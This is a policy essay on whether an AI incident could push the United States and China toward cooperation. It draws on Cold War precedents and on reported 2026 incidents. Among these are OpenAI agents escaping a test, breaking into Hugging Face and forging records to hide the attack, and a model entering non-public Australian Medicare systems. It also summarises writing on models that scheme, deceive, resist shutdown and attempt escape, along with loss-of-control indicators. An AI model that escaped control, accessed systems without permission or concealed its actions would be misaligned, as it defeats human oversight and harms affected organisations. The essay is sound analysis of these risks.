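A war game might frighten leaders in a way a report cannot, without the danger of a real crisis. The Pentagon tried something close to this with Proud Prophet, a game held in the summer of 1983, five months before Able Archer. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's journal War Room, describes the game. Thomas Schelling, the strategist who had promoted the hotline, suggested it and directed the umpires. Several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days, spread over seven weeks, using actual war plans. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey made the main American decisions through stand-ins, so that the other players would not know they were involved.

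The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. When Soviet forces broke through in Germany, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear shells, expecting a limited strike to make the Soviet team stop. The Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides explained themselves over a simulated hotline, but neither believed the other. The exchange grew until Weinberger ordered an all-out attack, and half a billion people died in the simulation.

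Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says it led Weinberger and Vessey to reject several strategies at once, including launching missiles on warning and using nuclear weapons early. But the evidence is thin, because the official report is heavily censored and the public account rests mostly on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who designed the game and stood in for Weinberger.

Even on their account, only the American side learned from Proud Prophet. Americans played the Soviet team, and the game was secret, so no one in Moscow could learn that it had alarmed the men in charge of American forces. After the game, Weinberger remained one of the firmest opponents of arms control in Reagan's cabinet. A simulated disaster can apparently make a government doubt its own plans, but for it to create a shared fear, both governments would have to play, or at least watch each other play, and their leaders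 would have to take part.

### Cheap measures and costly limits

The table covers too few cases to show that shocks are more likely to lead to measures that require little of states, but individual shocks provide better evidence. Within five months of Chernobyl, states agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents, but a duty to prevent them took eight years. Four crises in South Asia produced no limit on the number of warheads. After the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline required only that Soviet leaders change their minds, while a dispute over inspections prevented a full test ban.

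This is probably because fear fades faster than governments can work out the terms of a limit. They have to decide what to count, how to check it and what each side will give up, and the answers depend on military interests that a crisis doesn't change. A telephone line or a duty to report raises few such questions, so officials can finish the work while their leaders still care. A crisis mainly brings these simpler measures to leaders' attention. They are easy to agree on at any time, which also explains why they turn up so often in quiet years.

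Limits on weapons depended much more on verification. Observers could go anywhere in Antarctica, satellites could count missile launchers in 1972, and inspectors visited bases under the INF Treaty. The partial test ban is the only weapons limit in the table that followed a recent shock, and it banned only tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory.

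## Would both sides read an AI near miss the same way?

The Cuban missile crisis helped Washington and Moscow agree on a hotline because both leaders had waited for slow letters and drawn the same lesson. An AI incident could do as much for Washington and Beijing only if both governments understood it similarly. People who work on AI risk have argued about such warning shots for almost a decade. Most ask how "humanity" or "the government" would react, and say little about how two governments that distrust each other would.

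### The hope for a survivable disaster

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI work, describes a hypothetical future of the kind optimists have in mind. An AI system causes serious alarm, and governments manage to delete every copy of it. The United States and China both conclude that worse is coming. Each fears that the other will race ahead, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs, the long computations that produce AI models.

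*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an incident might succeed where arguments have failed, because governments seldom act on abstract risks but often respond to failures that have already happened. The post also gives two reasons to expect a survivable incident. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expected to be replaced might try to escape before it was capable of succeeding. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might overestimate its chances of escaping.

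The incident would have to be hard to explain away. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, catching a model subverting security measures would be enough if its actions made sense only as an attempt to escape. Milder behaviour might look too innocent.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, doubts that any event will be that clear. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), he describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each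 student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce warning signs but nothing that worked like a fire alarm, because people could always argue about what each sign meant. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

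Yudkowsky was writing about signs that human-level AI was near, but rival governments face the same difficulty with accidents. A president who treated an incident as a grave warning might look foolish or weak if Beijing dismissed it. The essayist Gwern wrote in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because someone else can always call the same event a minor bug. A reader quotes this in the comments on Holly Elmore's post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore recalls that ChatGPT alarmed her at once because she had already worked out what a talking computer would mean. She thinks earlier warnings failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

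One reader replied to Yudkowsky that smoke is public too, and that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If so, governments may need drills more than a clearer signal.

### The pandemic as a rehearsal

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, saw no reason to expect governments to do more after an AI incident than they had after COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions, yet governments had still not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, that ban should have been comparatively easy, because only a handful of researchers wanted to do the work, whereas enormous economic interests favour building better AI.

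Critics answered that COVID was only one case, and that governments had prepared for the year 2000 computer bug, tracked asteroids and, through the American Nunn–Lugar programme, helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

In 2025, after Soares wrote, members of the World Health Organization concluded a binding pandemic agreement, according to *When have warning shots led to international…*, an essay in the AI geopolitics newsletter The Option Space. The agreement took over three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Soares therefore seems to have been right about the research he wanted to stop, but too pessimistic about whether governments would respond at all.

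The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 may be the more useful precedent for rivals. Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether the virus had spread from animals or leaked from a laboratory, and The Option Space suggests that this prevented the quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. The essay concludes that a shock leads to international agreement most readily when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution exists, solutions are ready and the politics are favourable. An AI incident could most easily meet the second condition, harm that crosses borders.

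### What the writers say now

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that models had already lied, schemed and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the response was "a collective shrug". They argue that a disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a fairly weak AI, so companies could say the remedy is a better AI. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, companies might ask for freedom to build AI that defends against pandemics.

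Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an exception. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who were ready could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But this is an awkward precedent for an agreement between rivals, because if the American response went far beyond what the incident seemed to justify, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a pretext for holding China back.

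In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Soares called for treating the agents' escape as a warning "to not make them smarter", and said this would probably need global collaboration. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) instead presented it as a warning to the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. Both readings are sensible, but the first supports slowing down, while the second supports strengthening defences, perhaps with more AI.

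Some commentators found the limited damage reassuring. Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), compares them to people who see light rain at the edge of a hurricane and conclude that hurricanes are mild. But he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, and expects a few more chances to learn before AI is capable enough to avoid giving warnings. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies soon signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. Alexander thinks the letter made it common knowledge inside those companies that supporting a slowdown was acceptable. In that respect the letter worked somewhat like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, though only for Americans.

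*Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will treat the danger of AI like a possible war once they understand it, even without a disaster, because a single incident could kill them along with everyone else. The post cites nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. But those governments went on to build the bomb, and estimates of tens of millions of deaths did not lead them to an agreement before 1962.

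### How a fright can speed up a race

A shared fright might also make the competition worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it. A warning shot may persuade them that the harm would be greater than they thought, but this lowers the value of leading and of following by the same amount, so the advantage of leading doesn't change.

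In an invented example, one of two rivals, A or B, is bound to build the technology, and a disaster would do 50 units of harm to each. If the chance of disaster is 15% whoever builds it, A's expected loss is 7.5 units either way. A near miss that raises the estimated harm to 100 units doubles that loss to 15 but gives A no reason to change its plans, because the loss is still the same whoever builds. But suppose A thinks the chance is 10% if it builds the technology and 20% if B does. Going first then reduces A's expected loss by 5 units before the near miss and by 10 after it. If B is equally confident in its own engineers, both sides speed up.

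The calculation assumes that somebody will build the technology. If a dependable agreement could stop both sides, and the chance of disaster were 15% whoever built it, the agreement would save each side 7.5 before the warning and 15 after it. The same incident can therefore strengthen both the case for racing and the case for a treaty. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the two sides could reach a workable agreement at the time.

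### A nuclear crisis and an AI incident

The table compares an open nuclear confrontation, such as the Cuban missile crisis, with an AI incident in which a company loses control of a system.

| | Nuclear crisis | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | Two governments that can each make concessions | A company and its software; governments may find out later |
| Are both sides exposed at once? | Yes | Often only one, unless the system spreads |
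| Is the cause clear? | Mostly, because leaders gave the orders | Often disputed, and the company holds the best evidence |
| Can anyone hide it? | Not from the rival | Easily in a laboratory, less easily once outsiders suffer |
| What does it point to? | A danger that both sides created | A shared danger or the rival's carelessness |
| Does a survivable version come first? | It has so far | Smaller incidents have; experts dispute whether the most capable systems would allow one |

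The most important difference is probably whether both sides are exposed to the danger. In October 1962 neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could watch from a safe distance, whereas Chinese officials could read about the Hugging Face incident as foreign news. A system that copied itself across many countries would frighten more governments at once. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that no country could deal with such an outbreak without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. This kind of incident is the most likely to produce a shared fear, but it is also among the hardest to survive.

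AI agents can leave detailed records, so investigators might learn far more about an incident than anyone knew about the submarine B-59 in 1962. But they need help from the company responsible. Alexander reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model, which explained some technical details but did not identify the attacker. OpenAI then discovered and disclosed that its own agents were responsible. Axios reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the hack went on for days without OpenAI noticing. A government would struggle to notify its rival promptly of an incident that the company itself had missed.

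Chinese officials have already interpreted American AI in more than one way. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models as signs of a growing cyber threat (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The same week, his ministry wrote about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, treating the episode as evidence that safeguards everywhere were falling behind (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*).

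The two governments may also disagree about what control is for. Chen's first concern was that AI threatens China's political and ideological security. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime as well as to international security. If a chatbot spread dissent in China, Beijing might see a failure of control where Washington saw free speech. Experts also disagree about whether AI could escape human control, a debate that warnings from the industry have revived (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Either government could therefore find a specialist to support the reading it preferred.

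### A blackout with three explanations

Suppose an American company tells an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its customers' software. The agent gets into a Chinese electricity company's network and shuts down part of the grid. Three million people lose power for nine hours, and several hospital patients die.

Beijing could read the blackout as an attack that the American government ordered, using the company as cover. It could also read it as negligence, in which the company ignored a known danger and the government let it. Or it could read it as an accident, in which the company took sensible precautions and the agent still did something nobody intended.

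The agent's instructions would be the most useful evidence. Instructions that named the Chinese grid would make an attack likely, and negligence would be likely if they set broad aims and few limits. An order to stay out of other companies' systems would suggest an accident, especially if engineers had tested the controls meant to enforce it. Victims in other countries, including the United States, would make an attack less likely. But a blackout during a confrontation over Taiwan would look much less like a coincidence. A skilled attacker could fake most of this evidence, so Chinese investigators would want original records from several sources. The company might refuse to share its records because they contain trade secrets.

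If Chinese leaders saw the incident as an attack, they would be tempted to retaliate and would conclude that they need better agents of their own. If they saw it as negligence, they would demand compensation and tighter rules on American companies, though the incident could still lead to a duty to report, as Chernobyl did. They would have the best reason to cooperate if they saw it as an accident that happened despite good precautions, because the same thing could happen to a Chinese company.

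Some invented numbers show how much a prompt warning could matter. Before hearing from Washington, Chinese leaders put the chance that the incident was an attack at 40%, negligence at 35% and an accident at 25%. The chance that they agree to cooperate is 5% if they are sure it was an attack, 30% if they are sure it was negligence and 60% if they are sure it was an accident. They also think Washington would call within hours in 10% of attacks, 40% of cases of negligence and 60% of accidents.

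| What Beijing hears | Attack | Negligence | Accident | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 35% | 25% | 28% |
| A call from Washington within hours | 12% | 42% | 45% | 41% |
| No call within hours | 54% | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| A call, if attackers would call 40% of the time | 36% | 31% | 33% | 31% |

A call almost doubles the chance of cooperation compared with silence. In the last row, Beijing suspects that an attacker would also call to apologise, so most of that benefit disappears, and only evidence that is hard to fake can restore it.

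Investigators may not have a method for sorting these cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidental from adversarial incidents, but does not say how to tell them apart when an incident begins. AI could also introduce errors into the investigation. Torres (2026), in *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, relays a CNN report that a false, partly AI-generated intelligence report led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship.

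Public anger would probably favour the least helpful reading, which blames the rival state rather than AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, predicts this backlash if an adversary deliberately uses AI against infrastructure. If Beijing concluded that the blackout was an attack, Chinese citizens would have little reason to blame the technology. The post adds that people notice disruption to daily life more than technical sophistication. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused petrol queues across the south-eastern United States and a political uproar, while more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's grid made little impression abroad.

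### Agreeing beforehand what to look for

Governments could make an incident easier to interpret by settling some of these questions in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that if a rival mistook a military AI accident for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. The paper therefore argues that, before deploying autonomous weapons, states should agree on how to communicate.

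The warning method that Steven Kelly presented in China in April 2026 offers a possible shared vocabulary. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that the designers did not intend
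- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

In this framework, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases of real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

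The scale would not yet settle an argument about the blackout, because two honest governments could use it and disagree by two levels. As an isolated case, the blackout belongs at level 2, but it did measurable harm, which is a sign of level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. Engineers restored the power within nine hours, which suggests level 3.

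Reporting thresholds would work better if they depended on facts that both sides can observe. Under the American and Soviet agreement of 1971, each side judged for itself which incidents to report. A rule for AI could instead require notice within a few hours whenever an agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission, whatever the cause. This would produce many trivial reports, but officials would not have to decide in the first hours whether they were admitting to a catastrophe. The rule would still depend on somebody noticing the intrusion, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

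Joint exercises could test such rules. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their institute ran two tabletop exercises and found a gap in people's understanding of what loss of control could lead to. American and Chinese officials could work through the blackout, practise using the incident channel and find out which records each would need to see. Unlike Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, a joint exercise would also let each government see the other take the danger seriously. Neither would want to reveal how it traces real cyberattacks, so the organisers would have to invent the evidence.

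### Evidence from the laboratory

Companies and government institutes can also provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed test and show the results to both governments. The usual objection is that staged evidence persuades only people who were already worried. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how others excuse such results by saying that the model misbehaved only occasionally, that the situation was contrived, or that the model was perhaps playing a role. These doubts are often reasonable, because researchers who expect disaster have a motive to design tests that produce alarming results.

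But some opponents of cooperation have found staged evidence persuasive. Dodge and Hochberg took the shutdown experiment seriously but still wanted the United States to act alone. A demonstration run by one side can therefore create fear that the two sides do not share.

Scientific evidence has also moved governments to act without a disaster. According to The Option Space, chemical companies resisted limits on ozone-destroying gases for a decade after scientists first warned about the gases in 1974. Then in 1985 researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation, but George Shultz, the secretary of state, found the evidence convincing, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which helped. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable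 models, so evidence alone would probably achieve less.

Demonstrations might persuade more sceptics if the sceptics helped to design them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and only two answered. Officials and scientists in both countries could answer a similar question about control by writing down, before a test, what a model would have to do, how often and under what safeguards, for them to accept that it was dangerous. This would make it harder to dismiss the result afterwards. American and Chinese teams could then run the test separately, each on its own country's models, so that neither government had to rely on the other's word.

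## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI. In July, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face. In September, the two countries agreed to set up the incident channel, a link for telling each other about AI incidents. The breach came too late to have caused the first agreement, but it may have contributed to the second. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping made both agreements in person, and met again in November.

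| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cause alarm |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI |
| June | An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian Medicare service; Australia learns of it only in September |
| July | Agents built on OpenAI models break into Hugging Face |
| 20 September | The United States proposes an alert system for AI incidents |
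| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Fear of what a model could do

Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The alarm in April was mainly about what people might do with such a model. In July, American officials still feared that bad actors would use systems from Anthropic and OpenAI to exploit weak software, according to OODA Loop's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

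The American government responded at home first. Trump issued an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, and in July the White House launched Gold Eagle. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as a clearing house where officials, software providers and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate fixes for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The order came a month before the Hugging Face breach, so Washington didn't need an accident to act; a demonstrated AI capability was enough.

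Beijing was anxious about Mythos too. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, which relays accounts by Nikkei and Reuters, calls this one of the few points on which the two governments' positions overlapped. But Washington feared that China would build a model with the same abilities, while Beijing feared the one an American company already had. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both feared the same war, whereas these governments each feared the other having the tool, which is a reason to get ahead as well as a reason to talk.

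At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The summit came a month after the alarm over Mythos, so a connection is plausible. But Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to official talks in San Francisco in 2023, and a first round took place in Geneva the following year. An analysis from Fudan University therefore calls the new talks a "restart".

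Unofficial contacts had also continued. The Next Web reports that by September both governments had relied for months on a back-channel co-chaired by Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's head of research and strategy. Mundie, speaking for himself, proposed that the two countries monitor AI agents' activity in real time. Such contacts are the sort of preparation that Adler and Evangelista found behind Cold War arms control agreements. They favour the view that earlier groundwork led to the May agreement, though fear of Mythos may have affected its timing.

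### How the incidents gave the talks a subject

The summer's incidents changed the subject of the US–China talks. According to The Next Web, nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and forged records to hide it. Another group of agents ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. The two governments had agreed to talk without publishing an agenda. By early September, curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was the first item on the American list.

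The early American proposal asked companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would stop such attacks from spreading. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the idea of an alert system between governments to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two sides had discussed AI during their trade consultations. Less than a week later, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel.

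The breach acted much like one of Kingdon's focusing events, and the remedy had a precedent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi had agreed on a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with malicious cyber activity. The hotline was part of a dialogue that was to meet twice a year, according to the White House text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015).

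Cohen's stricter version of the crisis-first view fits the events less well, because it requires a frightened leader. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Before he met Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The officials who prepared the channel seem to have been more worried than Trump was when he approved it.

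Without the Hugging Face breach, the two governments would probably still have held AI talks in September. Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold them, and Xi's visit gave officials a deadline. But it seems about as likely as not that the talks would have ended without an incident channel. The American side might have spent the time on its complaint that Chinese laboratories had copied American models, and the Chinese side on chips.

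### One item among eight

The channel also resulted from a general improvement in relations. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the official Chinese list of the Washington summit's results. AI comes seventh, after subjects including Iran's nuclear programme, tariffs and drug trafficking, and just before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, although no recent military accident had prompted it.

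The channel was agreed in the same week as many unrelated agreements, which suggests that a thaw in relations, more than fear of AI, produced it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year, and that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that the two countries have created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who thought the working-level contacts could make this stability last longer than the leaders' personal diplomacy would.

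The thaw helps explain why the two sides could agree, but without the incidents, trade negotiators would not have thought of an alarm system for AI agents. Both contributed to the agreement, much as the Soviet quarrel with China and the fear over Cuba both contributed to the test ban of 1963.

Tying AI to trade is risky. The trade teams coordinate most of the talks because they already meet regularly, according to Reuters reporting that Fudan University cites. If the trade truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be the ones arguing about tariffs.

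Some people in both countries attribute the talks to which country is ahead in AI. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Bessent made that claim in June. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes his warning in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Later that month he proposed the alert system. Someone can want both to win the race and to be warned of accidents, but a listener in Beijing would have heard the first wish far more often.

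According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The Next Web reports that Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing now sees itself as an equal and worries less about American containment, and that this confidence makes it more restrained.

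These explanations cannot all be right about which side leads. But each side could enter the talks believing that the other needed the talks more, which makes an agreement easier to defend at home. That belief gives neither side evidence that the other fears losing control of AI.

### Two official texts

The governments announced the channel separately, and their texts differ in a way that could matter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

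Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, although the Chinese text does not use it. Most specialists reserve the term for AI far more capable than people. An official who read the American text in that sense might conclude that the channel covered only systems that do not yet exist, while one who read the Chinese text might expect a report on any serious failure of an AI model.

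At their May summit, the two governments had already agreed on words that they understood differently. Both described their aim as a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts of the summit and found that Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) also notes that the Chinese phrase concerns politics and economics as much as military power. Such vagueness lets both sides claim success at a summit, but it is much less useful to a duty officer who has to decide whether to send a warning.

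The texts also leave the purpose of the talks open. The dialogue is about "risks and benefits", and neither text mentions loss of control. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes that phrase from the Chinese account. Misuse means harm that people do with AI. The breach at Hugging Face was not misuse in this sense, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

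### Is the fear common knowledge?

Chinese leaders have said publicly that people might lose control of AI. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. The Next Web reports that by early September China's cyberspace regulator had warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". Officials may make these statements partly to justify tighter rules at home, but Americans can at least see that Beijing acknowledges the danger.

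The American position is less clear. In November Bessent named human authority over important decisions and pre-release checks on models as subjects for the talks. Trump has been dismissive. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI, but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. A Chinese official could take Bessent's words as the government's view or only his own.

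Common knowledge also requires each side to believe that the other is afraid, and the evidence for that is poor. At a recent meeting, American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, to protect China from AI. Someone familiar with the talks told Nikkei that the Chinese leadership seemed "overly confident" in it. The source was anonymous, and the Americans had an interest in exaggerating the danger. But if the description is accurate, some Chinese leaders regard runaway agents as mainly a foreign problem. A firewall might stop some traffic from agents abroad, but it could not stop a system already running on Chinese computers.

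Beijing has similar grounds for doubting that American fear is sincere. A blog with ties to CCTV, China's state television network, criticised Anthropic and argued that no one country or company should decide what makes a model safe. It wanted a "scientific definition" instead. If American safety warnings look like a way of holding China back, stronger warnings will look like further evidence of that aim. American analysts were similarly suspicious of Soviet alarm in the early 1980s.

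So the fear is not yet common knowledge, even in the looser sense of common p-belief. Each government knows that the other is willing to discuss the risks of AI, but neither seems confident that the other's leader would give something up to reduce them.

They could still agree on a channel, because reporting incidents is much less risky than holding back from a race. In the earlier illustration, side A needed to be more than 75% confident in B's restraint, because racing was worth 3. Suppose that A again gets 4 if both sides report and nothing if it reports alone, but that staying silent is worth only 1. A should then report if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do the same. The 63% confidence that was too low for restraint is high enough for reporting. The channel is therefore weak evidence of a shared fear, since it would have made sense even to two governments that were only mildly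 worried.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have settled some of this in private. The delay is not yet unusual. In 1963, American and Soviet delegates signed the hotline agreement eleven weeks after the Soviets accepted the idea, and the same interval after the Washington summit would end in mid-December.

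Staffing should be the easiest gap to fill. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to ask each other about serious cyber incidents through their existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to their statement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the centres already had staff on duty around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. The United States and China have named no such offices for AI. Without them, a warning could go unanswered, as American calls did after the Hainan collision.

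The threshold for reporting is a harder problem, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the incident until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

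A company could have concluded in good faith that the Medicare breach was too small to report, since the system provided statistics and nobody had been harmed. The Australian government, which owned the system, strongly disagreed. Australia is a close American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead, and Chinese engineers had found the traces in July, Beijing might have spent two months treating the breach as espionage.

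The table applies to the known incidents three thresholds that an American government might use to decide whether to notify another country.

| Incident | Did it do serious harm? | Did it enter a foreign government's system? | Did it enter any system abroad without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare service, June | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July | Arguable | No | Probably not, as the company is American |
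| German wiki | Probably not | No | Yes |

No single threshold covers all three incidents. A rule about foreign systems would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, which did most to give the talks a subject. Bessent described the channel differently, as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Under that description, Washington would have to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face breach if somebody judged it serious, even though no Chinese computer was involved. Such notice would be useful because a failure in one company's agents may soon appear in a rival's. But each government would have to report its own companies' embarrassments to a competitor.

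Some invented numbers show the trade-off. American AI agents enter Chinese systems without permission 200 times a year, and two of these cases are serious. If Washington reported every case, Beijing would receive about four reports a week, only one in a hundred of them serious, and its officials might soon stop reading them closely. If Washington reported only the cases that companies had judged serious, and companies recognised 60% of the serious ones in time, Beijing would have much less to read, but about one serious case every fifteen months would go unreported. A rule that required reports only for entries into government networks, hospitals and electricity companies might work better than either, because even a harmless entry there looks like an attack.

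Any rule would depend on companies reporting incidents to governments, because a government can pass on a warning only after receiving one. Australia did not learn of the incident involving its own system for three months. European law already requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has filed a report with the European Commission. The Chernobyl convention is in this respect a closer model for the channel than the 1963 hotline, which two leaders could use when they chose, because the convention specifies when governments must report an accident.

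The third gap concerns what happens after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A minimal response might be to confirm receipt, preserve the records and hold off retaliation for a day or two while engineers investigate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. That would help with ordinary failures, but investigating a real attack would also require sensitive details.

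### Shenzhen, and the meeting due in Miami

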